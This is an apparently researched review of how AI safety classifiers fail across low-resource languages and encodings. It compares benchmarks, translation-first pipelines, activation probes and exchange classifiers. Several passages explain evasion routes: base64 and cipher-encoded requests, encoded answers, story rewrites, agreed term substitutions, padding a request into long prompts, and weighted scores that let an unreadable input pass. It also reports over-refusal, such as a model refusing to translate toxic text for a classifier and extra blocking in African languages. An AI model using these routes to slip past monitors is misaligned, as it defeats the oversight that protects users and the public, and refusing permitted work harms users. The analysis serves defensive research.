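*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, January 2026) tested 15 models in ten languages: Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. The tests started from questions that 155 doctors, teachers, religious leaders and other professionals in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers. One question was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm.

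For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules on how a chatbot should respond in that country. Other language models then wrote two conversations, one in which the chatbot followed the rules and one in which it broke at least one. The tested models judged whether each conversation was acceptable. The table shows some of their F1 scores.

| Model | All in English | African conversations, English policies | All in African languages |
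|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen 8B, prompted only | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 32B, prompted only | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted only | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
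| DeepSeek 3.1 671B, prompted only | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The first four guards have their own fixed categories of harm and were not designed to apply a new policy, which helps explain why some did badly even in English. Their low scores in African languages are worse than they look, because a guard that flagged every conversation would score about 67 if half the conversations broke the rules, as the design intended. Nemotron Safety Guard v3 only matched that score, and the other three scored lower.

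Larger models did not reliably do better. When everything was in African languages, Qwen's 32B model scored less than 2 points higher than its 8B model, and gpt-oss-safeguard's 120B version scored 26 points lower than its 20B version. DeepSeek 3.1 scored highest, but still almost 18 points below its own score in English.

Operators can probably avoid part of this loss by writing the policy in English and leaving users' messages in their original language. Eleven of the 15 models did worse when both the policies and the conversations were in African languages than when only the conversations were. Even with English policies, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 11 points lower on African-language conversations than on English ones.

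Translation errors may also explain some of the gap. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate and kept a translation only if an automatic check scored it above 70%. Native speakers reviewed 20 items in each of four languages. The check gave the conversations in Ewe and Swahili almost the same average score, about 97%, but models misjudged 41% of the conversations in Ewe and 19% in Swahili. The models may understand Ewe poorly. But the check relies on a GPT model, so it may also understand Ewe poorly and miss translation errors.

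The test that Azime and colleagues published in October 2026 covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, with about 1,000 prompts in each. The language model Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in particular countries, with two safe and two unsafe requests for each. In a scenario about charity fraud in the Democratic Republic of Congo, a safe request asks how to register a charity in Goma, and an unsafe one asks for a phishing email that impersonates the UN refugee agency. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labels and translations.

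ShieldGemma 9B averaged a weighted F1 of 53.1% in the African languages. Weighted F1 averages the scores for safe and unsafe prompts, weighted by the number of each, so random guessing would score about 50% here. Nearly half the guards scored no higher than ShieldGemma 9B, and its 27B version scored lower. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while the other guards tended to flag harmless requests.

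AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general-purpose model with extra pretraining on African languages, averaged 90.6% without guard training. It is the same size as the smaller ShieldGemma. Closed models from large companies generally did well too, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in African languages than in English.

Azime and colleagues also built a guard with only 270 million parameters from AfroXLMR, a 2022 model adapted to African languages. They trained it on prompts from their own collection in the ten languages and English, plus English prompts about 40 African countries. They describe it as competitive with models up to 30 times its size and compare it directly with ShieldGemma 9B. This comparison favours the small guard because its training and test prompts came from the same process, although the test scenarios were new to it. The guard still did better in English than in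 African languages.

Waiting for bigger base models therefore looks like a poor plan for these languages. Tripling ShieldGemma's size did not help, but African-language text and a modest set of labelled examples apparently did. The closed models' results suggest that general progress could eventually help too, once it extends to guard-sized models.

The same study has some evidence of overblocking in current commercial systems. When Azime and colleagues asked three models to grade other models' answers, some of the requests failed or hit a safety block. For safe prompts, Claude Fable 5's failure rate, including blocks, was 3.4% in English and 10.8% in African languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded every safe case, but its failure rate on unsafe ones rose from 5% in English to 36% in African languages. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never failed in English or African languages. The failures could come from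 the models' own refusals or from separate classifiers, so they don't show which component treats the languages differently.

### Harms that depend on local knowledge

A translated test measures whether a guard can recognise a familiar harm in another language. Recognising some harms also requires local knowledge, which a guard can lack even if it processes the language well. For example, Buddhists perform a bathing ritual at the beginning of the Songkran festival in Myanmar but at the end in Thailand, so a description that is right for one country can be inappropriate in the other.

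Replacing the names and festivals in an English example, as Joshi and colleagues did for NVIDIA's guard, doesn't produce an example of this kind of harm. They kept each example's original message and intent, which may be why the replacements added so little beyond plain translation.

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, separated familiar and local harms in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They used three sets of prompts:

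- **Familiar harms** come from existing English tests, with human-corrected translations.
- **Local topics** are safe and unsafe prompts that native speakers wrote about their own cultures.
- **Local taboos** ask a model to encourage, explain or recommend things that people in a particular country should not do.

The table shows scores in English, then the average in the Southeast Asian languages. Scores are the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores the percentage of items that are harmful.

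| Model | Familiar harms | Local topics | Local taboos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 / 90.4 | 97.3 / 95.7 | 56.7 / 47.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 / 84.6 | 94.6 / 84.7 | 46.0 / 32.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0 / 83.2 | 97.2 / 95.3 | 52.2 / 55.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, prompted only | 89.5 / 86.7 | 96.8 / 94.2 | 59.5 / 51.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted only | 89.3 / 87.5 | 98.0 / 97.0 | 65.8 / 65.3 |
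| GPT-4o, prompted only | 94.9 / 92.3 | 98.9 / 98.1 | 65.2 / 59.7 |

Local topics alone caused little trouble. But Llama Guard 4 scored 46.6 points lower on taboos than on familiar harms, even in English. Changing the language of the familiar harms lowered its score by only 8 points.

Some of the drop comes from how the score is calculated. The taboo set has more borderline prompts, which Tasawong and colleagues counted as safe. That leaves a smaller share of harmful prompts, so even a random ranking would score lower. The annotators also disagreed more about cultural content. Some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others did not, so there was no local consensus for a guard to match.

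More pretraining could supply some of the missing knowledge. Between the 4B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, the taboo score rose 14 points in the Southeast Asian languages and 6 in English, nearly closing the gap. But the larger model still scored only about 65 in both. A version of Gemma 27B adapted to the region did no better, scoring 65.4 in English and 64.7 in the Southeast Asian languages.

In *SEA-Guard* (2026), Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues tried to supply local knowledge through safety training instead. They had language models write and label prompts and answers on 53 cultural subjects, producing 870,000 samples per language. Native speakers reviewed a selection and judged 8% of it, mostly in Burmese, to be both poorly written and poorly labelled. The researchers also chose base models that already did well in Southeast Asian languages.

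The 12B version scored 79.5 on prompts and 75.2 on answers in the cultural tests, compared with 75.1 and 55.2 for ShieldGemma. Its scores varied by less than a point across the Southeast Asian languages. Language models produced the training data, so they must already have contained much of the relevant knowledge, which the guard learned to apply. The method would work less well for a community that those models contain little information about.

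Pretraining can teach a model what a phrase means to a community if people write about it online. It is less likely to teach slang that spreads through speech or private messages, or that appeared after the data was collected. It also can't determine what an operator should block when a community disagrees, but a written policy can help. In UbuntuGuard, general-purpose models applied country-specific rules almost perfectly in English, although the conversations may have been easy to judge because a model wrote each one to follow or break the rules.

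### Models that are less safe in English

Some models are more vulnerable to harmful requests in English than in low-resource languages. This was true of 22 of the 61 closed-model configurations that Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested in May 2026 for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They gave each configuration MultiJail's 315 harmful requests in ten languages and collected ten answers to each, about 1.9 million in total.

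A raw failure rate doesn't show whether the model, the language or the particular request is responsible. To separate these, Zhang, Patel and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of questions together. Here the models are the students, and a safe answer counts as correct:

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

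θⱼ is model j's general safety, and δⱼL adjusts it for language L. On the other side, βᵢ is the difficulty of request i in English, γL is the general difficulty of the language, and τᵢL is any extra difficulty of that request in that language. αᵢ measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. σ converts the result into a probability. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

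Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0. The chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili adds a general difficulty of 0.5 and this request has an extra difficulty of 1, the chance in Swahili falls to σ(0.5), or 62%. A δ of 1.5 in Swahili would bring it back to 88%, so a model can be as safe in Swahili as in English even if Swahili makes requests harder.

The 22 configurations come from far fewer models, because the researchers tested each model with up to four sampling settings. The 22 are all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers found that failure to understand the other languages explained only 2.2% of Grok's answers. A second set of requests, XSafety, also produced 22 such configurations out of 53, with more GPT models and fewer Grok ones.

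The study is good evidence that a model's refusals needn't be weaker in less common languages. But it measures whether models give harmful answers, not whether classifiers detect harm. An operator using one of these models could still have a classifier that misses harmful requests in Bengali. The study also includes no language as poorly supported as Ewe or Wolof, and Azime and colleagues often found answers in African languages that were unhelpful only because the model wrote the language badly.

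Even in this study, rarer languages had more requests with unusual extra difficulty, at 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven. Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in extra difficulty, though it caused a few extreme cases, such as when a request to "hot-wire a car" became one to warm it.

Native speakers also reviewed 30 well-translated requests with extreme values and found cultural or conceptual mismatches in 12. Some requests mentioned American slurs or institutions that meant little in the other language. These tests require knowledge of the United States, which is the reverse of the problem in Southeast Asia. An accurately translated test can therefore still mismeasure safety in another country.

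### Translating into English first

An operator can translate each message into English and classify the translation instead of using a multilingual guard. This should help if the translator handles the original language better than the guard does.

*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether translating text into English first helps classifiers detect toxic language in 17 languages. In 13 of the 16 languages where a comparison was possible, the best pairing of translator and English classifier had a higher AUROC than the best available classifier working in the original language. This comparison favours translation because there are more pairings to choose from. When both methods used the same multilingual classifier, translation still did better in 12 of the 16. But it did better in only three of the seven languages where a classifier had training data from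 the same source as the test.

Translation tended to help more in languages with more text online and better translation systems, so it is least useful where guards most need help. In six of seven low-resource languages, translating the text and then using a small English classifier worked better than asking Llama 3.1 8B to judge the original. But this may be due more to Llama's weakness than to the quality of the translations.

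Safety training can also interfere with translation. Llama sometimes refused to translate toxic messages for the classifier, especially in Thai. Fine-tuning Llama for translation reduced refusals in every language, but detection improved mostly in well-supported languages.

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built *X-Guard*, a guard that identifies a text's language, translates the text into English, and then classifies it with a 3B model. For the translation, they extended mBART-50, a small model, from about 50 languages to 132. They tested the guard on 500 model responses, translated by Google into the other languages.

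| | English | 132 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 70.4% |
| Recall on harmful text | 96% | 65% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 23% |

About 55% of the test responses were harmful, so flagging every response would be about 55% accurate. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to translation failures. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference, averaged 39.7 in the languages mBART-50 already supported and 19.1 in the ones they added.

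Translation and guards tend to fail in the same languages because both need enough text to learn from, but the overlap isn't complete. X-Guard was more accurate than Llama Guard 3 8B in Hindi (85.0% against 72.8%) and Thai (81.0% against 75.0%), but much less accurate in French (70.4% against 87.2%). An operator would do better to choose the method for each language than to translate everything.

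Better translators should make this approach work in more languages. X-Guard's translator started from a 2020 model, and Burkert and colleagues found that the best recent general-purpose models preserve far more meaning in low-resource languages than the average model does. Judging by UbuntuGuard's English scores, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B should score about 97 instead of 78 if a translator could turn the African-language conversations and policies back into English without errors.

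A correct translation can lose what makes a message harmful. Upadhayay and Behzadan warn that their system has trouble with native slang and culturally specific harm. If a phrase that looks harmless is a threat in one community, a literal translation gives the English classifier only the harmless meaning.

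## Can a classifier keep up with everything the model it protects can read?

For an attacker, the gap between the classifier and the model it protects matters more than the gap between English and other languages. If the protected model can follow a request that the classifier can't read, the request gets through, even if the classifier's average score is excellent. Better base models improve both the classifier and the protected model, so progress alone doesn't close the gap between them. That gap does seem to be closing for natural languages, where small models are catching up with large ones. Encodings are harder, because people can keep inventing new ones. The most promising defences use the protected model's own activations or check its answer, so a second model doesn't need to read the request.

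### The exposed region

Call the set of inputs that the protected model can act on M, and the set that the classifier can read well enough to judge C. The exposed region E is the part of M that lies outside C. Its size is

|E| = |M| − |M ∩ C|

where M ∩ C contains the inputs that both can handle. A better base model enlarges M when a developer uses it for the protected model, and C when a developer uses it for the classifier. The exposed region shrinks only if M ∩ C grows by more than M does.

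Suppose an attacker has 100 languages and formats to choose from, and the classifier can read only those that the protected model can also read.

| | Protected model reads | Classifier reads | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base models | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| New base models, classifier gains more | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| New base models, classifier gains less | 80 | 60 | 20 |

In the last row, the classifier reads a third more languages and formats than before, yet the attacker has five more ways in.

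Wei and colleagues made this argument in 2023 when they called for "safety-capability parity", warning that attackers will use any abilities a model has that its safety mechanisms lack. Their tests show how a more capable model can be vulnerable to an attack that mostly fails on a weaker one. They gave two OpenAI models 32 harmful requests in base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% and unclear responses to 91%, which they attributed to its inability to understand the encoding. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% and no unclear responses. A filter built on GPT-3.5 would probably have missed the encoded requests.

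Wei and colleagues expected this mismatch to grow with scale, but two things could limit it. A classifier has an easier job than the model it protects, because it only has to recognise a dangerous request, not carry it out. The number of natural languages is also finite. Once the largest models understand nearly all of them, their language coverage stops growing and smaller models can catch up.

Anthropic's exam scores for its large and small Claude models, each relative to that model's own English score, give a rough idea of whether this is happening. The table shows by how many points the small model trailed the large one.

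| | Late 2024 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Swahili | 19.2 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Yoruba | 18.8 | 27.6 | 11.5 |

In Swahili, the gap between the small and large models narrowed steadily. In Yoruba, it first widened, because the large model improved by 15.4 points and the small one by only 6.6, then narrowed as the large model approached its ceiling. So the relative-capability argument fit Yoruba well for one generation but poorly for the next. The last column probably overstates how well the small model would work as a classifier, since the newest models reasoned at maximum effort before answering.

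### Why guards stay small

An operator could avoid the problem by screening every message with a model as capable as the protected one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that this could double the cost of running the service. Even much smaller classifiers are expensive. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first Constitutional Classifiers, which screened for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, raised computing costs by 23.7%.

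Speed also matters, because users wait while a classifier runs. Verma and colleagues timed several classifiers on the AdvBench prompts using one GPU. PolyGuard (7 billion parameters) took 410 seconds, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) took 87, DuoGuard (1 billion) took 5, and their probe took 0.04.

Ordinary tests may not reveal a small classifier's weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues gave three sizes of Google's Gemini 2.5 the same instruction to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. On short requests, the smallest, Flash Lite, missed 11% and the mid-sized Flash missed 9%. When the request was inside a very long prompt, Flash Lite missed 55% and Flash missed 6%. Similarly, the smaller Qwen3Guard models' scores fall further outside English than the larger models' scores do. But size doesn't guarantee better detection, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest of the three, missed more than Flash on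 both short and long prompts.

An operator can partly compensate for a weak classifier by lowering its threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company kept a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cybersecurity, so the classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses. When the previous model, Fable 5, launched, its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

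A wider margin helps with requests that a classifier scores as slightly suspicious, but it may do nothing for a request the classifier can't read at all, because that request could score as low as small talk.

### When only the user's request changes language

A guard's weakness in a language can matter even when the material it has to judge is in English. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (October 2026) introduced LinguaGuardBench, which tests classifiers that decide whether an AI agent may take its next step. Each of the 1,220 steps comes with the user's request, a record of what the agent has done so far and the action it proposes, such as sending a message. The researchers translated only the request, so the correct verdict stayed the same.

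The researchers ran 19 guards, though not all of them in every language. Verdicts sometimes change for trivial reasons, so the researchers also measured how often they changed when only the spacing of the English requests was altered. They subtracted this rate from the rate of change after translation. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, for nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

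| | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general-purpose models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four purpose-built agent guards | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| All nine | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Rewording the request in English had much less effect, so the guards were mostly reacting to the language. The purpose-built guards were the least stable, perhaps because their developers trained them on English examples. This fits the earlier finding that English-only safety training can make a guard worse than its base model in other languages.

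A changed verdict can be an improvement. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili, the most of any guard, but it blocked fewer harmless steps in all five languages than in English. Among the other guards, the type of error tended to depend on the model's size. With Amharic requests, the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 blocked 5.0 percentage points more of the harmless steps than in English. The 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano caught 7.4 points fewer of the harmful steps, down from only 54% in English.

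The frontier models Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no significant change in recall or false positives in any language tested. At first sight, this is what the relative-capability argument predicts, since a large protected model would understand requests that confuse a small guard.

However, the researchers didn't run Claude on Swahili or Amharic. They ran Gemini on both, but its verdict on every English-language step stayed the same when they removed the user's request. The record of the agent's actions was apparently enough for Gemini to reach a verdict, so its stability doesn't show that it can read Amharic.

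The averages also depend on few requests, since the 1,220 steps come from only 58 user instructions. A single Turkish instruction made the 7.6-billion-parameter TS-Guard block 92% of its steps instead of 12%. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so they used two AI judges and back-translation to check those versions. The general trend across five languages is more convincing than any one guard's result.

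### Encodings and how many there can be

Encoded requests are much harder for guards to classify than requests in low-resource languages. Verma and colleagues tested 11 guards and their own probe on prompts in 20 encodings. The table compares accuracy on these prompts with accuracy on prompts in low-resource languages.

| Classifier | Low-resource languages | Encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 41.3% | 16.1% |
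| Llama Guard 2 | 62.2% | 16.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| AegisGuard, defensive version | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| PolyGuard | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| OmniGuard (Verma et al.) | 85.6% | 73.1% |

Five of the seven test sets behind the encoding scores contain only harmful prompts, and the other two are about half harmless. So a classifier that flagged nothing would score about 14%, and one that flagged everything would score about 86%. Judged against these baselines, the first two Llama Guards flagged almost no encoded prompts. From the first generation to the third, Llama Guard's accuracy rose 35 points in low-resource languages but only 9 points on encodings.

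AegisGuard scored 83.2%, while Llama Guard 1, the model NVIDIA trained it from, scored 16.1%. AegisGuard probably flagged nearly everything it could not read, rather than learning to decode any of it.

The probe is harder to judge. It averaged 73.06% on encodings and 86.22% on natural languages. On the two mixed test sets, it averaged about 76% over all languages and encodings, so it can generally tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. But flagging everything would score higher than 73.06% on encodings, so that score alone doesn't show how well the probe reads encoded text. The probe had also trained on 8 of the 20 encodings, and 14 of the 20 are the same letter-shift cipher with different shifts, so the test covers fewer kinds of encoding than the number suggests.

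Encoded text can also be put in other modalities, such as images. Verma and colleagues' image probe caught every harmful request written as rotated or mirrored text in a picture, but only 0.40% of those written in base64. Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 98.8% of the base64 pictures. That set has no harmless pictures, so it's unclear whether the guard decoded the text or flagged anything that looked like base64.

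A natural language needs a community of speakers, who usually leave some text for a model to learn from, whereas an encoding needs only a rule. Substitution ciphers are just one family of encodings, and reordering the alphabet gives 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, of them. Developers can't collect safety examples for every rule, so a classifier has to generalise to encodings it has never seen. On this view, a classifier can reach full coverage of languages but never of encodings.

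Most of those 4 × 10²⁶ ciphers are useless to an attacker if the protected model can't decode them. When Wei and colleagues tried a standard letter-shift cipher, GPT-4 gave unclear responses to 62% of requests and Claude v1.3 to 91%. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), Youstra and colleagues built a test for attacks that use a company's fine-tuning service to teach a model a cipher. They had to drop two of the more secure ciphers because the model couldn't produce harmful answers in them even after training.

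Models can also decode disguised text with varying success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured how much Claude Opus 4's abilities declined under two attacks that disguise both requests and answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and 15% under the second. An attacker who needs expert help may therefore get past the classifier but receive bad advice.

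A classifier can safely miss an encoding that the model it protects can't read, but the set of readable encodings changes with each new base model. Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow the letter-shift cipher and guessed that GPT-5 might. A new model may understand requests in an encoding that its predecessor couldn't read, while an older classifier still can't read them.

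Operators have some options for encodings that they lack for languages. An ordinary program can decode a standard format such as base64 before it reaches the classifier. Operators can also set the classifier to treat unreadable text as suspicious. Few people chat in cipher, so this would mainly inconvenience programmers who paste encoded data. The same policy for languages would block harmless messages from Amharic speakers.

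A classifier may also need very few examples to handle a new format. Verma and colleagues trained their probe only on ordinary English, then tested it on requests rewritten as computer code. It did no better than guessing at first, but with fewer than five examples of each format it came close to 100%. However, the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which made them easier to tell apart. Somebody also has to notice a new format before they can supply examples of it.

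### Reading the protected model's activations

A probe avoids much of the relative-capability problem because it takes the protected model's own activations as input. An encoded request is of little use to an attacker unless the model can decode it, and if the model does, the meaning should be somewhere in its activations. But the probe still has to detect harm in those activations, and its training inputs may have been very different from the encoded request.

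Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into this problem with long prompts. They built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now uses in its public deployment of Gemini. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
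|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe that takes the highest short passage | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The first probe calculates a score for every token and averages them:

s = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for the j-th of n tokens, and w is the probe's learned weights. Suppose a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 10 per token and the other 900,000 tokens score −1. The average is still almost −1, so the probe misses the request. The second probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps only the highest average, so a single harmful passage is enough to flag the prompt, however long the rest of it is.

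Both probes were trained only on short prompts, so the activations for long prompts must have contained a usable signal, which the first probe lost when it combined the scores. A probe that uses the protected model's activations may therefore not cover everything the model can read, even in English. Similarly, in a rare language, a probe trained on English can miss harm that a probe trained on that language would catch.

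The better probe had more trouble with disguised requests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and the prompted Flash model missed 21%. A full language model can reason about the request behind a story, while a probe can only use what the protected model represents as it processes the prompt.

To get some of the benefits of both, Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide clear cases and sent uncertain ones to a prompted model. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though these estimates were very uncertain. This design misses harmful requests that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because they are never sent to the larger model. Du and colleagues found that models' confidence falls less than their accuracy outside English, which suggests that such misses could be more common in other languages.

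Anthropic uses a similar combination. In the final system from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a guard fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_guard

Anthropic tested the system on real traffic in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which scores conversations without affecting users. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. It used 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break it.

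Combining the probe and the guard helped because they tended to make different mistakes. But under this formula, a guard that can't read an input could outweigh the probe's warning. Suppose the system flags any exchange with a combined score above 0. If the probe gives an encoded request a score of 3 and the guard, unable to decode it, gives it −4, the total is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15 and the request passes. With a probe score of 6, the total would be 1.5 and the request would be flagged. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic chose the weights for its own tests. Still, a weighted average like this works best when both classifiers can read the input.

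Neither company breaks down its main results by language, so the results don't show whether the probes work as well in Swahili as in English. The best results by format come from Youstra and colleagues, who trained probes on activations from several fine-tuned models and left some ciphers, including whole cipher families, out of the training data. The probes detected over 99% of harmful requests, including those in unseen ciphers. They also beat two prompted classifiers, a separate frontier model told to look for encoded messages and the fine-tuned model itself, at every trade-off between recall and false positives.

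This strongly supports the idea that a probe can still work when the protected model reads formats the probe has never seen. The evidence has an important weakness, though, because for the models that had learned a cipher, the test included only harmful encoded requests. Youstra and colleagues measured false positives on models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes instead. A probe could therefore have done well partly by detecting that a message was in cipher, regardless of what it asked for. That would be good enough for an operator who is happy to block all ciphers, but it is little evidence of how well a probe would handle new languages.

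Building a probe requires access to the protected model's activations, so a business that rents a closed model depends on the provider to build one. Each probe is also built for one model. Its weights may carry over fairly well to a successor, but Tsatsos's results suggest that its threshold may need to be reset even when only the style of the prompts changes.

Self-assessment, in which the protected model judges its own conversations, is another way to match that model's abilities. Anthropic has used it since June 2026, and it takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Zhang and colleagues report that it flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

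The 94% measures agreement with another classifier, so harm that both miss in a rare language wouldn't lower it. The assessment also comes after the model has answered, so it can help the company find and ban a persistent attacker but can't stop the first harmful answer. And a conversation that misled the model into giving a harmful answer might also lead it to assess that answer as acceptable.

### Checking the answer

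Output screening depends less on the language or format of the request. A user might ask for malware in Amharic, in a picture or in a cipher, but if the model answers in plain English, the classifier only has to read English. On LinguaGuardBench, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash could judge an AI agent's actions without seeing the request. Classifiers' performance also tends to differ less between languages on answers than on requests.

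The advantage shrinks when the answer comes in the same form as the request. A chatbot usually replies to Amharic in Amharic, so the classifier still has to read Amharic, though it has more text to work with than a one-line question provides.

Attackers can also ask for an encoded answer. In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 9% of requests when only the request was in base64, and to 34% when the answer was too. For Claude v1.3, the figures were 0% and 38%. A classifier that could read only plain text might have caught the plain-text answers but not the encoded ones.

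A classifier can learn a fixed encoding such as base64, or a program can decode it. Answers whose meaning depends on the request are a bigger problem. If a user and a model have agreed to replace dangerous terms with harmless ones, the answer looks innocent to anyone who hasn't seen the agreement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that such attacks could get past Anthropic's earlier system, which judged requests and answers separately.

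Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the model's answer as it is written, together with the request. In human testing, attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. That is about half the rate, but the earlier rate would have produced only about 4 in 226,000 attempts, so chance could explain much of the difference. The first attack that got the model to answer all the test questions took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 for the earlier system. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the system it replaced, which is one reason Anthropic then added the probe.

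Reading both sides of the conversation helps only if the classifier can follow what the user and model have agreed, so a small classifier may again fall behind the model it protects. A probe that runs while the model writes is more likely to keep up, because to write a disguised answer the model has to keep track of what it means. Youstra and colleagues tested probes on encoded requests but not on the answers.

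When a classifier screens an answer as it appears, the user may see part of the answer before the classifier has enough text to flag it. In its tests of individual classifiers on recorded attacks, *Constitutional Classifiers++* counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, and it acknowledges that this may understate how often attacks succeed. An operator can hold back text until the classifier has checked it, but the user then waits longer for every answer, including harmless ones.
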